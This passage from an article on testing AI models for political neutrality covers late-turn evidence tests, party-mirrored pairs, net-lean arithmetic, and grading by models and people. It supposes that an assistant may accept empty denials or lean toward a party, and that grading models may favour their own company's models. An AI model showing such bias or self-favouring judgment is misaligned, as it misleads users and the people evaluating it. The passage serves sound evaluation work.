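The score is a difference because an assistant that always follows the newest turn would look excellent if the testers tried only decisive evidence, as would one that never updates if they tried only denials. Both score zero on the difference. A fixed-depth policy also scores zero whenever the late turn falls below its limit, because the assistant ignores both the amended bill and the denial.

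This test also catches a fault that the order test can miss. An assistant that sides with whichever turn has the latest date would accept every empty denial, but its rate of change in the order test could be zero because rearranging the packet doesn't alter the dates.

The two assistants that score 55 would behave very differently in practice. In a long political dispute, most late turns repeat earlier points. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 late turns are empty and 100 are decisive. The assistant in the example would wrongly change its answer 225 times and miss 20 real corrections, for a total of 245 mistakes. The cautious one would make 45 wrong changes and miss 40 corrections, for a total of 85. A developer should therefore publish both rates beside the score.

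Many late turns, such as Vance's argument about parole, have some substance but don't settle the dispute. The testers can include a fourth version of each dispute with such a turn, to check that the assistant reports it without changing its verdicts on the law.

### Mirroring the parties

Testers swap the party names and leave everything else unchanged. In one version, a Republican makes an accusation and a Democrat denies it, and in the other they switch roles. The assistant should reach the same conclusion about the accusation both times.

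Real disputes are hard to mirror. If the testers made Jeffries the accuser and Johnson the bill's defender, a model might detect that the story was false and summarize it differently for that reason. The testers can avoid this problem by inventing the politicians and bills. They also have to swap vocabulary that signals a party, such as "illegal aliens" and "undocumented immigrants", or choose subjects with no such vocabulary.

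Suppose a test uses 200 mirrored pairs. In 26 pairs the assistant is kinder to the politician when the text calls them a Democrat, in 10 it is kinder when the text calls them a Republican, and in the other 164 it treats both alike. The net lean towards Democrats is (26 − 10) / 200, or 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. Random variation tends to go in both directions, so it mostly cancels out in the net figure.

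The result should also include the total number of changes. An assistant with 18 changes in each direction has no net lean, but its answer still changed in 36 of 200 pairs, either because the party label affected it or because the assistant's answers are unstable. Repeating some pairs without swapping the names would show which explanation is more likely.

### Who grades the answers

These tests produce about 1,550 answers from 200 disputes for the order test, 100 for late turns, 50 cut at five depths and 200 mirrored pairs. Journalists in the EBU study said fully checking one answer could take several hours. Answers to narrow questions take much less time to check because the testers have already worked out what each packet supports, so a grader only has to record whether the answer is yes, no or something else.

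AI models will still do most of the grading, but they shouldn't work from memory. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models relying on their training scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 on a measure of fact-checking accuracy, and did better with carefully chosen evidence. A grading model should therefore have the log, the documents, and a warning that the log may be incomplete.

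High agreement between graders can be less impressive than it sounds, because some of it may be due to chance. Forum AI's judges and experts agreed 86% of the time. If each group failed a quarter of the answers, they would agree on 62.5% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement rises from the chance level toward perfect agreement, would then be 0.63. If the experts passed 95% of the answers, a judge could agree with them 95% of the time by passing everything.

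In Anthropic's test, two grading models agreed on about 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed on 85%. The models were consistent, but they could still both be wrong, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may rate the same arguments as reasonable. When the magazine Statement asked ChatGPT about Forum AI's study, the reply was that the experts were measuring resemblance to professional journalism instead of closeness to the truth. ChatGPT is not a neutral source on a study that tested it, but the same objection applies to any panel whose members share a background.

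A biased grader can make an assistant appear to have a political lean it doesn't have. Suppose a grading model overlooks a Republican's reply in 10% of the summaries that contain one, but a Democrat's in only 4%. It would report a 6-point gap in coverage even if the assistant had included the reply in every summary. Testers can detect this bias by giving the grader mirrored summaries, with the parties swapped. A grader may also favour answers from its own company's models, so testers can hide the assistant's name and use graders from at least two companies.

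People should grade a random sample of perhaps 200 answers, plus every answer on which the models disagree. Two people who lean towards different parties should grade each answer separately before comparing notes. The published results should include how often they disagreed, because averaging their grades would hide the disputes that cause the most trouble.

People also need to check whether each late denial in the test is really empty and each piece of evidence really decisive. If Republican and Democratic reviewers disagree about an item, it doesn't belong in that part of the test. Vance's parole argument would probably split them, but it can still be useful as an item where the right answer is "depends on the definition" and an assistant loses points for choosing a side.
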